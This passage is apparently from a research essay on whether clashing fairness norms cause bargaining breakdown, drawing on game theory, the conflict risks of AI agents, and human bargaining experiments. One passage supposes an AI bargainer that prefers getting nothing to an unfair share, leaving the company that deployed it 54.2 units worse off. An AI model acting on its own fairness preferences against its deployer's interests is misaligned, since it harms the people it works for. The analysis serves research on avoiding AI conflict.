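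Two developers might each choose a fairness norm for bargaining advantage and train a system that sincerely insists on it. Examining the systems would then reveal no strategic motive, and neither system would concede after learning more about the other. The developers could still end the deadlock if they can be reached in time and would rather change a norm than lose what is at stake.

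## Whether clashing norms are a separate cause

A sceptic can accept that A and B sincerely hold different principles and still deny that this explains why they end up with nothing. Suppose A learns for certain that B will not take fewer than 45.8 units of the cluster. A can now have 54.2 units or none, and 54.2 is better even if A thinks it deserves 66.7. If A is rational, it accepts 54.2, and a rational B likewise concedes if it learns that A will not lower its demand. On this view, a clash of norms would never ruin a deal between informed and rational agents, so the real cause must be whatever keeps them from being informed or rational.

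### The objection step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Each party would do better to accept the other's terms than to have no deal.
2. Each party knows what the other will do.
3. Each party does whatever gives it the highest payoff, given what it knows.
4. A party's payoff depends only on what it receives.

If all four premises are true, a party that faces a firm opponent concedes, so the two never hold firm together. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows more generally that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others have chosen, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition of an equilibrium. Demands of 66.7 and 45.8 units are not an equilibrium, since either agent could ask for less and get something instead of nothing. Whenever A and B make these demands,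 at least one premise must be false.

The first premise, that conceding is better than a breakdown, has held in every clash on the cluster so far. It fails if each side's principle awards that side everything, because whoever concedes then gets nothing, which is no better than a breakdown. Each side can know exactly what the other will do and still have no reason to concede. The territorial disputes Goddard describes come close to this.

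The second premise requires more than knowing each other's payoffs, which does not tell A or B what the other will do. Aumann and Brandenburger also prove a theorem for two players who do not know each other's choices and only assign probabilities to them, called conjectures. If the players know each other's payoffs, rationality and conjectures, then the conjectures form an equilibrium. Examples in the paper show that the result fails if any one of these conditions is missing. Complete information, which economists usually take to mean that players know each other's payoffs, is therefore not enough to rule out a clash.

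There are three ways to explain why A and B insist. They may misjudge each other's strategies, they may care about fairness for its own sake, or they may be following a policy that somebody set before they met.

### A wrong guess about the other side

Suppose A and B care only about their payoffs from compute. A can insist on 66.7 units or settle for the 54.2 it would get under B's principle. If B yields with probability q, insisting is worth 66.7q to A, while settling guarantees it 54.2, so A should insist only if q is above 54.2/66.7, or 81%. B can insist on 45.8 units, worth 54.2 to it, or settle for 33.3 units, worth 46.2. It should insist only if A yields with probability above 46.2/54.2, or 85%.

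If both agents insist, both beliefs are badly wrong. Agents with correct beliefs can clash only occasionally. If B yields 81% of the time and A yields 85% of the time, neither can gain by behaving differently, and they clash in 2.8% of cases. The table gives the corresponding figures for two other pairs of principles.

| Principles (A, B) | Excess demand, in units | A insists if B's chance of yielding is above | B insists if A's chance of yielding is above | Most frequent clash with correct beliefs |
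|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.9 | 93% | 93% | 0.5% |
| Nash, egalitarian | 12.5 | 81% | 85% | 2.8% |
| Utilitarian, egalitarian | 29.8 | 64% | 59% | 15% |

When two principles nearly coincide, an agent gains little by insisting on its own, so insisting is worthwhile only if the other is almost certain to yield. Wrong guesses about whether the other will yield therefore explain clashes between distant principles better than clashes between close ones. Kokotajlo's two systems that punish bullies follow the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky principles. If they fought over the cluster because each expected the other to concede, each would have to be 93% sure of a concession, so it is more plausible that they were following a rule.

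Where wrong guesses do explain the breakdown, it counts as miscoordination in the 2022 taxonomy by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* sets out the taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The taxonomy keeps private information and commitment problems from Fearon's list, but drops the assumption that parties will coordinate on an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. It assumes only that agents maximise their expected payoff given their own beliefs, which can be wrong about each other's plans.

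Clifton argues that the taxonomy covers nearly every way rational agents can reach an outcome they all like less than some alternative. The argument relies on a known theorem. If agents have complete information, can make commitments that depend on each other's, and can randomise together, then every efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. So when such agents still fight, they have missed a good equilibrium. They may have settled together on a bad one, which Clifton considers unlikely, or failed to coordinate on any. An agent might also avoid cooperating because it fears that others will punish cooperators, but Clifton calls this implausible.

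Even agents that can read each other's code can miscoordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Each person submits a program that can respond to the other's. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

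Now suppose each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that holds out for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that rigidly insists on the other slot. The best reply is to insist rigidly. Both people work this out and submit the rigid program, so they never meet. Neither needs to be very confident that the other will give way. Winning is worth 3 and giving in is worth 1, so insisting is the better choice if the chance that the other gives way is above one third.

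Even players who know all the payoffs and reason carefully about each other's rationality can take a long time to agree, as *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (Friedenberg 2019) shows. In its model, players become unsure of each other's plans only after a surprise move. A player may still hold back a good offer early on, for fear that it would make the other more optimistic about what comes later. This causes delay rather than breakdown, but it shows that doubts about strategy can hold up agreement even when there are no doubts about payoffs.

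Long relationships are another reason to distinguish the two kinds of doubt. Friedenberg, in the supplement to that paper, points out that unions and firms, or divorcing couples, have often had years to learn each other's preferences. If one side has ever seen the other concede, it knows the other was able to concede then, and could doubt it now only if it thought that ability had since diminished. Incomplete information is therefore a weak explanation when such parties fail to agree.

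Even when bargaining fails through miscoordination, clashing norms help explain the failure. They determine what each side asks for, and they may also produce the false confidence that the other side will give in. An agent that finds its own principle obviously right may expect any reasonable counterpart to accept it. For example, two drivers may collide at an unmarked junction because one learned that traffic from the right goes first, the other learned that the wider road has priority, and each expects the other to stop. The drivers miscoordinated, but anyone who wants to prevent another collision needs to know about the two rules.

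A simple remedy for guesswork is to let each party find out what the other will do before committing. Disclosure failed in the earlier dispute over territory because both sides treated their principles as binding. But if A cares only about compute and B makes a binding final offer of 54.2 units, A no longer has to guess and will accept. An experiment reported in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games* supports this. People played a demand game in which one player had an outside option, and outcomes became more efficient when the players could chat beforehand. They improved again when the players could also propose and accept binding contracts. The remedy is harder to apply to agents like Alice and Bob, who have strategic reasons not to look at each other's commitments.

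### Preferring nothing to an unfair share

The objection also fails if falling short of the norm is itself a cost. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, a person who considers the share s fair and puts weight β on fairness will accept no less than

(1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs)) / 2β

When the weight β is large, the most a person will give up is roughly √(s/β), so the weight has to quadruple to halve the concession. This is why the mild clash over the cluster became irreconcilable only when the weight reached about 127.

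Deadlock is also possible under other formulas. The main requirement is that each person's smallest acceptable share rises continuously as they give fairness more weight, and approaches the share they consider fair. Suppose the two fair shares add up to 1.2. Any division then leaves at least one person 0.1 or more below what they consider fair. If both care enough about fairness to refuse a share that far below, no division is acceptable to both. Birkeland and Tungodden add that no allocation of bargaining power can then produce an agreement, because power only affects which of the acceptable divisions the parties choose.

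When clashing norms prevent a deal, the outcome can still be efficient. Take the two executives with a weight of 8 on fairness, who consider 0.8 and 0.75 of the bonus to be their own fair shares. If they split it 55–45, the first has a utility of 0.05 and the second has −0.27, so the second would rather get no bonus. Every other split also leaves at least one of them below zero. A lottery doesn't help, because in this model people always prefer getting a gamble's average share for certain to taking the gamble. Given the executives' preferences, then, no agreement was better for both than no deal. Strictly speaking, this is not a breakdown, and it doesn't raise the puzzle of why rational parties pass up mutual gains.

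Clifton's taxonomy puts such cases in a separate category, for conflict that is not costly to at least one agent. One example is "unforgivingness", a preference for punishing the other side indefinitely over accepting any settlement but one's own. Two unforgiving agents with different preferred settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. The executives are milder, because they just walk away and take no satisfaction in the other's loss. But for them too, learning more about each other only confirms that no deal is possible.

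Clifton considers the extreme cases unlikely and worries more about weaker versions of the same preferences, which shrink the range of deals and so make other problems worse. The executives can still agree at a weight of 6, for example, but the possible deals span only about 2% of the bonus, so a small error about how much the other cares would be enough to ruin the talks.

Whether anything was lost also depends on whose interests count. If A is an AI system that would rather have no compute than an unfair share, A may be content with the outcome, but the company that deployed it is 54.2 units worse off. Clifton makes the same distinction between conflict that is bad by the AI systems' standards and conflict that is bad by ours.

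When fairness norms matter, full information requires A to know what the compute is worth to B, which share B considers fair, and how much B cares about fairness. If B's views on fairness are secret, the breakdown may be an ordinary case of private information. If nothing is secret and there is still no deal, none of Fearon's three causes applies. His proof that a bargaining range always exists assumes that the parties care only about their own shares and the costs of fighting, not about whether the division is fair.

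Since the parties do not want the deals on offer, any remedy has to address their preferences, preferably before those preferences form. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward conflict-prone preferences. For example, training that selects whichever agent does best relative to its opponents gives agents a reason to hurt an opponent even when doing so also hurts them.

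### Following a policy fixed in advance

The remaining possibility is that A and B do not decide anything when they meet. In the setting of Stastny and colleagues, two companies train their systems separately, and the systems can fail to agree even though each has full information about the other's rewards. A system that has learned to play its half of the Nash equilibrium will also play it against an egalitarian, unless its training taught it how to respond to one. In the repeated concert game, one of the paper's algorithms does not classify the egalitarian's behaviour as a violation and has no response to a different norm.

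The third premise of the objection is then false. Training may have maximised something, but the finished system does not calculate whether conceding would benefit it. Telling it that its opponent will never yield, or showing it the opponent's code, therefore does not change its behaviour. Information about strategies helps only if it is available while someone can still change the system's policy.

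This explanation leaves open why each company chose a norm that would clash with the other's. If A's company cares only about compute, it should train a rigid Nash bargainer only if it is at least 81% sure that B's company will deploy a system that yields. A clash then means that the companies miscoordinated in the same way that A and B did on the first account. If a company would sincerely rather lose the compute than accept an unfair deal, the breakdown comes from its preferences.

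A company may also never have considered the question. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and colleagues which found that fairness in bargaining between language models emerges from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and that no one explicitly guarantees it. A norm acquired this way is neither a strategy nor a preference of anyone's. It also falls outside Clifton's taxonomy, which covers only agents that maximise expected payoffs. This origin of a rigid norm seems the easiest to overlook, because no one has made a decision that they could later reconsider.

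The companies can prevent the clash by agreeing on a norm before deployment, or by building systems that can follow more than one norm, which Stastny and colleagues call norm-adaptive. Both measures have to come early, whereas a bargainer who is merely guessing could still accept a final offer at the last minute.

### How separate is the cause?

A clash of norms can be worth naming as a cause of breakdown even though the sceptic is right that it never ruins a deal by itself. Breakdown also requires a wrong guess, a strong enough preference for fairness, or a policy that nobody can change in time. The accepted causes depend on other conditions too. On Fearon's account, private information leads to war only if its holder has a reason to lie, and a shift in power does so only if nobody can enforce a deal.

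Classifying a breakdown over clashing norms as miscoordination settles little, because a taxonomy meant to cover every case must have a place for it. Comparing remedies is more useful, and clashing norms call for different remedies from Fearon's causes. A greater ability to make credible commitments should solve commitment problems, but Clifton warns that it could increase the risk of conflict from incompatible commitments. It therefore makes little sense to classify clashing norms as a commitment problem.

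Clashing norms are more closely related to miscoordination. When A and B care only about compute and guess wrong, the clash of norms is one source of miscoordination among several, since Schelling's two letter writers miscoordinated without any norms. When A and B care about fairness itself, or follow a norm that nobody chose, their failure need not involve a guess, so calling it miscoordination would stretch the term.

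### Would capable agents converge on one norm?

Someone who accepts all this may still expect all capable agents to end up with the same norm. Clashes would then be rare, but any that occurred would have the same cause.

There is reason to expect some convergence between fairness norms, because impartial principles tend to agree when the parties are in similar positions. Even when their positions differ, bargaining pressures may favour particular divisions. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, the party with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the parties towards an equal split. But the same model can produce unequal splits if one party is a stronger bargainer.

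The thresholds for the cluster provide a similar argument for the Nash principle. A needs to be 81% sure of a concession before it insists on the Nash division, while B needs to be 85% sure before it insists on the egalitarian one. Under the rule that the party needing more confidence gives way, B concedes. This rule always favours the division with the larger product of gains, because comparing 54.2/66.7 with 46.2/54.2 amounts to comparing the two products. The Nash principle is therefore a natural choice for agents who think about risk in this way, but an egalitarian can ask why willingness to risk a breakdown should determine what is fair.

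Selection could also bring norms together. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which decentralised agents converged on equitable splits when the market selected for them. It also cites an older, contrary result by Lewis and colleagues, in which training negotiators purely to maximise their own reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides. Evolution does not always eliminate stubbornness, either. Clifton mentions a model by Abreu and Sethi in which a minority of unyielding bargainers survives because being more rational carries a penalty.

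Finally, many AI systems learn from similar data. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents built on models from three companies all fell back on asking for equal amounts in 11% to 16% of rounds. A shared habit like this could prevent clashes, but about half of these requests coincided with outcomes that the agents could have improved on. Trained models also reproduce the biases and power inequalities in the human negotiations they learned from, according to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026).

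*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni 2023) gives the best-developed reply to the convergence argument. It addresses a popular proposal that DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, under which an agent binds itself to ask for a fair share and is more likely to refuse an offer the more unfair it is. DiGiovanni grants for the sake of argument that all agents who ask for something fair would ask for the same thing, but argues that the proposal would still work only if nearly everyone adopted it or the other side adapted to those who did. An agent that refuses to adapt for fear of exploitation cannot be confident that its counterpart will be more flexible.

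DiGiovanni accepts that capable agents tend to converge on the best methods for many problems, but gives three reasons to doubt that nearly all of them would converge on the policy for bargaining. Agents may have to make important commitments before they are very capable. Two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still apply it differently, as Alice and Bob might. There may also be no single best method, because how well a method works depends on which other agents one meets.

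The last reason is the most important, and the cluster shows how it works. Suppose A has always traded in a market where counterparts in B's position concede 90% of the time. Insisting on the Nash division earns A 60 on average, compared with 54.2 for conceding, so it learns to insist. If they conceded only 70% of the time, insisting would earn 46.7, and A would learn to concede. Suppose B comes from a different market, where agents in A's position concede 90% of the time. B earns 48.7 by insisting and 46.2 by conceding, so it also learns to insist. Each agent has correctly learned from accurate data that insisting is better in its own market, but they get nothing when they meet. If they had always traded in the same market, at least one of them would have done better by conceding.

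Commenters on the post raised two objections. One commenter argued that an agent can make a moderate demand without reasoning exactly like its counterpart, because it may be able to see from the counterpart's code that a high demand would fail, or may expect most agents to reject deals that aren't roughly fair. DiGiovanni agrees that both possibilities are important. But an agent committed to a high demand can use the same argument, since others can see from its code that a low offer would fail. And if some agents are committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with every agent is risky.

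The same commenter asked why people should work on these problems, given that future AI systems will be better at bargaining theory and will know the situation they face. DiGiovanni replied that skill at other problems may not carry over. In many cooperation problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents agree on which outcome to aim for and only need a way to trust each other, which conditional commitments can provide. In bargaining, they disagree about the outcome itself. People might also make poor decisions about commitments and build them into early systems before those systems can correct them.

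DiGiovanni writes that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, that fair demands are usually safer because more agents accept them, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric ideas of fairness. The disagreement is about whether one can rely on this when the stakes are high.

DiGiovanni's initial concession also leaves out half of the problem. If agents all tried to be fair, they would stop demanding 90%, but they would still have to agree on what is fair. In the cluster example, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian principles all treat the parties symmetrically, yet they give B anywhere from 33.3 to 45.8 units. Agents seem most likely to settle on the same principle if they come from similar training and bargain in the same market, and least likely if their owners trained them separately and expect them to bargain against each other.

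## Evidence from human bargaining experiments

A direct test of whether clashing norms cause breakdown would compare pairs of people who share a fairness norm with pairs who don't, keep the money and information the same, and count how many pairs in each group fail to agree. In the best-known experiments, which are less direct, experimenters changed a condition that made a second norm relevant or gave people a reason to favour one norm, then measured how often talks failed.

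### Equal tickets or equal money

In 1979, the economists Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each person had a separate cash prize, and each ticket gave them a 1% chance of winning it. If they didn't agree in time, both got nothing. Because each person could only win their prize or get nothing, their number of tickets measures their payoff, whatever their attitude to risk. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian principles all give each person 50 tickets, regardless of the size of the prizes.

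People divided lottery tickets very differently when they knew each other's prizes. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports an experiment with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. In the eight pairs who knew only their own prizes, the two shares differed by 2.5 tickets on average. In the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets on average, a split of about 67 to 33. Equal expected winnings would have required a split of 75 to 25. The outcomes also varied more when both prizes were known, and the standard deviation of the difference rose from 4.6 tickets to 19.3. *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) reports that the agreements formed two clusters, one at equal tickets and the other at equal expected money.

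Both clusters are forms of equality, so these players resemble the two egalitarians who disagreed about whether to equalise compute or payoffs.

In the next experiment, Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested who has to know about the prizes for the second norm to appear. One person in each pair could win $20 and the other $5. An equal split of the tickets would be worth $10 to one and $2.50 to the other on average. Equal expected money requires 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player, which is worth $4 to each. If each player insists on the norm that favours them, the $20 player asks for 50 tickets and the $5 player asks for 80, which is 30 more than the 100 available.

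Each player knew their own prize. The experimenters varied who also knew the other player's prize, and whether both players knew who had this information. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentage of pairs that failed to agree.

| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who had the information | Players were unsure what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
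| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

Deals clustered around 80–20 as well as 50–50 in all four conditions in which the $5 player knew both prizes, and in none of the others. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player could have proposed 80–20 out of fairness, but deals stayed around 50–50. The 80–20 norm therefore mattered only when the $5 player, who would gain from it, knew enough to invoke it.

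Its effect on breakdown was smaller than one might expect. When both players knew who had the information, telling them the prizes raised the failure rate only from 14% to 17%. When they were unsure what the other knew, it rose from 8% to 26%, or to 33% if only the $5 player knew both prizes. Roth reports that failures were significantly more common in those last two conditions than in the rest. In the 33% condition, a $5 player who honestly described their prize might not be believed, and could not tell whether the other player really doubted them or was only pretending to. That problem is closer to private information than to normative disagreement. The norm did little harm in the comparison between 14% and 17%, which is closer to a counterfactual test because it adds a norm without adding a secret about the prizes.

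### Guessing which norm will prevail

The players who held out may have believed in their norm, or they may have expected the other side to give in. Their earnings fit the second explanation. In the conditions where players were unsure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got better deals but reached fewer of them, and the two effects cancelled out in their average earnings. Roth concludes that they were weighing bigger demands against the risk of disagreement about as well as they could. Some may still have thought 80–20 was fair.

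The method used for the cluster gives a rough estimate of how many failures guesswork alone could cause. Suppose each player can only insist on the norm that favours them or settle for the other's. A $5 player gets 50 tickets by settling and 80 if insisting works, so insisting is better on average only if the other player settles more than 62.5% of the time. A $20 player gets 20 tickets by settling and 50 if insisting works, so the threshold is 40%. If the $20 players settle 62.5% of the time and the $5 players 40% of the time, no player can gain by changing strategy, and both insist in 22.5% of cases, so the talks fail. When both players knew both prizes, Roth and Murnighan observed failure rates of 17% and 26%, one below this estimate and one above it.

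The match may be partly luck, since between 8% and 14% of pairs failed to reach a deal even when neither player could have argued for 80–20. But *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining* (Roth, 1985) takes a similar approach, using a simple model in which bargainers try to coordinate on one of two focal points. The model reproduces some of the observed pattern of disagreements.

However, players could not turn any number they liked into a credible position. In a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan, players knew each other's prizes only in units of an artificial commodity. They could argue and bluff as much as players who knew the prizes in dollars, but the information did not affect the outcomes in the same way. Roth infers that a position is credible only if both players can see why someone would hold it. So a norm may help a strategic bargainer even when neither side feels bound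 by it.

Experience can also decide which norm seems credible. In a 1983 experiment by Roth and Schoumaker, which *Nash Bargaining* describes, one player had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize. If their first demands were incompatible, each could repeat the demand or accept what the other had offered. Each player played 25 games and believed that every opponent was a person, but in two of the three groups the first 15 opponents were computer programs. One set of programs got players used to deals that gave the $10 player about 80% of the tickets, and the other got them used to equal shares. In the last 10 games, players bargained with each other and could see their opponents' recent records.

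*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), cites the experiment as evidence that such training can have lasting effects. It also cites *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) for the same point. In that experiment, different groups learned to use four bargaining solutions in Nash's game, and the experimenters then observed how well the training held up over a long series of games.

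These groups resemble the markets in which A and B learned to insist on different divisions. But Roth and Schoumaker matched people only with members of their own group. Pairing a $10 player who had learned to expect 80% with a $40 player who had learned to expect half would have come very close to the direct test.

### Favouring the norm that favours oneself

On the cluster, different principles clashed only when each party held the one that favoured it. People often judge fairness in their own favour, which psychologists call self-serving bias, so such pairings probably occur more often than they would by chance.

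*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a demonstration by Messick and Sentis in which one person has worked 7 hours and received $25, and participants say how much a second person should get for working 10 hours. Those who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined themselves as the 7-hour worker said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give the 10-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. So those who stood to gain from proportional pay endorsed it almost fully, while the others chose a figure about halfway between the two norms.

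Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues then used a simulated lawsuit to test whether this bias causes impasse. A plaintiff sues a defendant for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knows that the other has too. They have 30 minutes to settle. If they fail, the defendant must pay an amount that a judge has already chosen after reading the same pages. Neither side knows this amount. Every five minutes without a settlement costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. Before the talks, each person predicts the judge's award and says what settlement would be fair.

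In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer varied when people learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant. Of the pairs who learned this before reading the evidence, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. The evidence, fees and judge were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from how knowing one's side affects one's reading of the case. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein attribute this bias to selective evaluation of information. Someone who already knows they are the plaintiff can give more weight to whatever helps the plaintiff.

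*Creating Convergence* tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. Everyone knew their role from the start, but half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions of the judge's award fell from $21,783 to $4,676. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias had not helped. People who heard about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

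The students earned a reward for predicting the award accurately, so they were not just posturing. Their errors were both sincere and self-serving, which makes it hard to classify a breakdown as one or the other. A negotiator with this bias would fail the role-reversal test, as would an opportunist who knowingly cites whichever principle benefits them most, but the biased negotiator would not know why.

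It is less clear that these people disagreed about fairness. The plaintiff and the defendant were also predicting what the judge had decided, and two optimists can fail to settle even if they share every moral principle. The predictions of pairs who never settled differed by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 for pairs who settled. But optimism doesn't explain everything. A full half hour of deadlock cost the two sides at least $50,000 in fees, so at the start even a pair that was $41,800 apart should have been able to find a settlement that both preferred to waiting for the judge. After a round or two, the fees they could still save no longer covered the gap. Something else kept these pairs from settling in the early rounds, perhaps a refusal to accept unfair terms or a hope that the other side would give in, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. We would learn more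 about fairness norms from a version in which both sides knew the judge's award but could still disagree about whether it was just.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, measured fairness more directly. In their experiment, failure to settle started a strike that was costly for both sides. People's judgments of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strike lasted. This evidence is about delay, and it is correlational. People who are stubborn for other reasons may both want more and consider a larger share fair.

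The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein studied negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania and found a link between self-serving judgments and impasse. Much of the bias was in which other districts each side considered comparable to its own. Both sides could therefore agree that teachers should earn what similar teachers earn elsewhere and still favor different salaries. The negotiators were experienced, but this did not obviously protect them from the bias.

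Loewenstein explains such failures in terms of fairness rather than prediction. In an interview for Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, he says that people will often take a loss to avoid a payoff they consider unfair. If one person will give up at most 8 poker chips and the other will accept no fewer than 12, no deal is possible. Birkeland and Tungodden's model predicts deadlock under the same condition.

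### Claims that people have earned

Lawsuits and lottery prizes assign people a position by chance, but in many real disputes people think they have earned what they are asking for. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2005), Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl had people earn unequal claims on a sum of money through a quiz. The sum then shrank below the total of the two claims, and each pair had to negotiate a new division. The old claims had no legal force, but the person with the larger claim could argue for dividing the sum in proportion to them, while the other could argue for equal shares.

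The claims, which Gächter and Riedl describe as moral property rights, influenced the opening offers, the concessions, how long people bargained and whether they agreed at all. The settlements generally fell between the two norms, so an earned claim usually changed the terms of the deal without preventing it. This experiment comes closer than the lawsuit to a disagreement about fairness, because both people knew how much money there was and how each claim had come about, and they had no judge's decision to predict. But neither could be sure how firmly the other would insist, so uncertainty about strategy remains a possible cause of the failures to agree.

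People with a stronger claim do not always press it. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which two players had four aces between them, worth £10 if pooled. Each player wrote down a demand without talking to the other, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than £10. If one player contributed three aces and the other contributed one, sharing in proportion to the aces would give them £7.50 and £2.50, while equal sharing would give them £5 each.

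Among players with three aces, 52% asked for £5, 24% asked for £6 and 12% asked for the full £7.50. Among players with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% asked for £2.50. Random pairing of these players would produce a clash in about 17% of pairs, because the player with one ace wants £5 and the other wants £6 or £7.50. In another 25%, the player with one ace asks for £2.50 and the other asks for £5 or £6, so part of the money goes unclaimed.

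This counts against Birkeland and Tungodden's assumption that the two sides rarely claim too little, because here claiming too little was more common than a clash. The assumption may still hold for what people consider fair, which is not always what they demand. A player with one ace may think that £5 is fair but ask for £2.50 because the other player might insist on £7.50. If so, fear of a breakdown kept the demands compatible, as a shared norm would have, but left some of the money unclaimed.

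### Refusing and punishing

The ultimatum game resembles the earlier test of a final offer made in secret. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but according to Isoni and colleagues, responders often reject offers below 20%. If the game is anonymous and played only once, a rejection is good evidence that some people will give up money to avoid an unfair outcome.

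It is not yet evidence of a clash between norms, since both people may agree that an equal split would be fair while one tries to get more. It also may not be about fairness as such, as Isoni and colleagues list several other possible motives, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs or a wish to repay unkindness.

Fabian Winter, Heiko Rauhut and Dirk Helbing used this game to look for different norms in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* (2012). Participants stated in advance how they would respond to each possible offer, which reveals much more about their standards than a single decision. Some were egoists, some followed a norm of equality, and some followed a norm of equity, which rewards people according to their contribution. A fourth group, whom the researchers called "cherry pickers", adopted whichever norm was better for them. So sincere disagreement and self-serving choice can both occur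 in the same experiment, and the participants' average behaviour would not show either.

Winter and colleagues also distinguish disagreement about which norm applies from disagreement about how far a norm should restrain self-interest. Two people who both believe in equality can have the second kind of disagreement if one of them thinks a small departure from equality is acceptable. To an outside observer, this would look like a disagreement about which norm applies.

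Punishment can make conflicts of this kind worse. In *Normative Conflict and Feuds* (2012), Nikos Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening studied groups whose members could contribute money to a common project and then pay to reduce each other's earnings. Equal contributions produce equal earnings when everyone benefits equally from the project, but when some members benefit more than others, the group has to choose between equal contributions and equal earnings. Punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud in these unequal groups. The threat of feuds helped to sustain cooperation, but the feuds cost groups everything they gained from cooperating.

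This is a mild human version of the feud in the repeated concert game. Unlike in bargaining, the group members never had to agree on a deal, and a feud only reduced their gains. The comparison does show clearly that the same opportunity to punish did more damage when two norms were plausible. But a member who retaliates may sincerely think the punishment was unjust, or may just be angry about losing money.

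### When rival norms only shift the deal

In several experiments, two fairness norms were available but bargaining almost never broke down. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen had 10 pairs of students divide 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. Every pair split the chips 40 to 20, which gave each student 40 cents, rather than taking 30 chips each. The students talked face to face at the same table, which may have made an unequal payoff harder to defend.

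Roth and Malouf repeated the comparison with anonymous players at computer terminals. Each pair of players had 12 minutes to divide a set of chips, usually while typing arguments to each other. In some conditions, a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. Only 7 of 184 games (4%) ended without a deal, and neither unequal values nor knowing about them significantly affected this rate. When the values were unequal and both players knew it, 37 of the 41 efficient agreements gave the players equal chips, equal money, or a split in between.

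If these players could only have insisted on one norm or settled for the other, guesswork could have caused many more failures. In the simplest game, equal money meant 75 chips for one player and 25 for the other, so the demands could exceed the total by 25 chips. The calculation used for the $20 and $5 players then gives a failure rate of about 17%, four times the observed rate. But these players could also propose divisions between the two norms, and many did. Two conditions for breakdown were met, since the players' norms differed and their ideal demands were jointly infeasible, but few players insisted on those demands.

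It isn't obvious why breakdowns were so much more frequent in Roth and Murnighan's experiment, where players could also type messages and propose compromises. The larger gap between the prizes and the uncertainty about what the other player knew may both have contributed. Isoni and colleagues conclude that players faced with conflicting focal points compromise between them. This is a fair description of most pairs, but it leaves out the quarter or third that failed to agree in the conditions with the most breakdowns.

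Compromise is much harder in a matching game. Isoni and colleagues report a 2016 experiment by Bett and colleagues in which two players separately chose between payoffs of (7, 6), which has the larger total, and (6, 6), which is equal. They got nothing unless they made the same choice. Player 2 gets 6 either way, so the players' interests barely conflicted. In both roles, 60% of players chose the larger total and 40% chose equality, so two players picked at random would match only 52% of the time.

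Self-serving bias can't be the main explanation, because the players who gained from the larger total chose it no more often than the players who didn't. The failures seem to reflect uncertainty about which of two reasonable standards the other person would use. But players can also fail to match when there are no rival norms. In a 2008 experiment by Crawford and colleagues, players tried to match on one of two options, one of which had a more prominent label. When all payoffs were $5, random pairs would have matched 64% of the time. When each option instead gave one player $5.10 and the other $5, the figure fell to 38%, even though the payoffs differed by only 10 cents.

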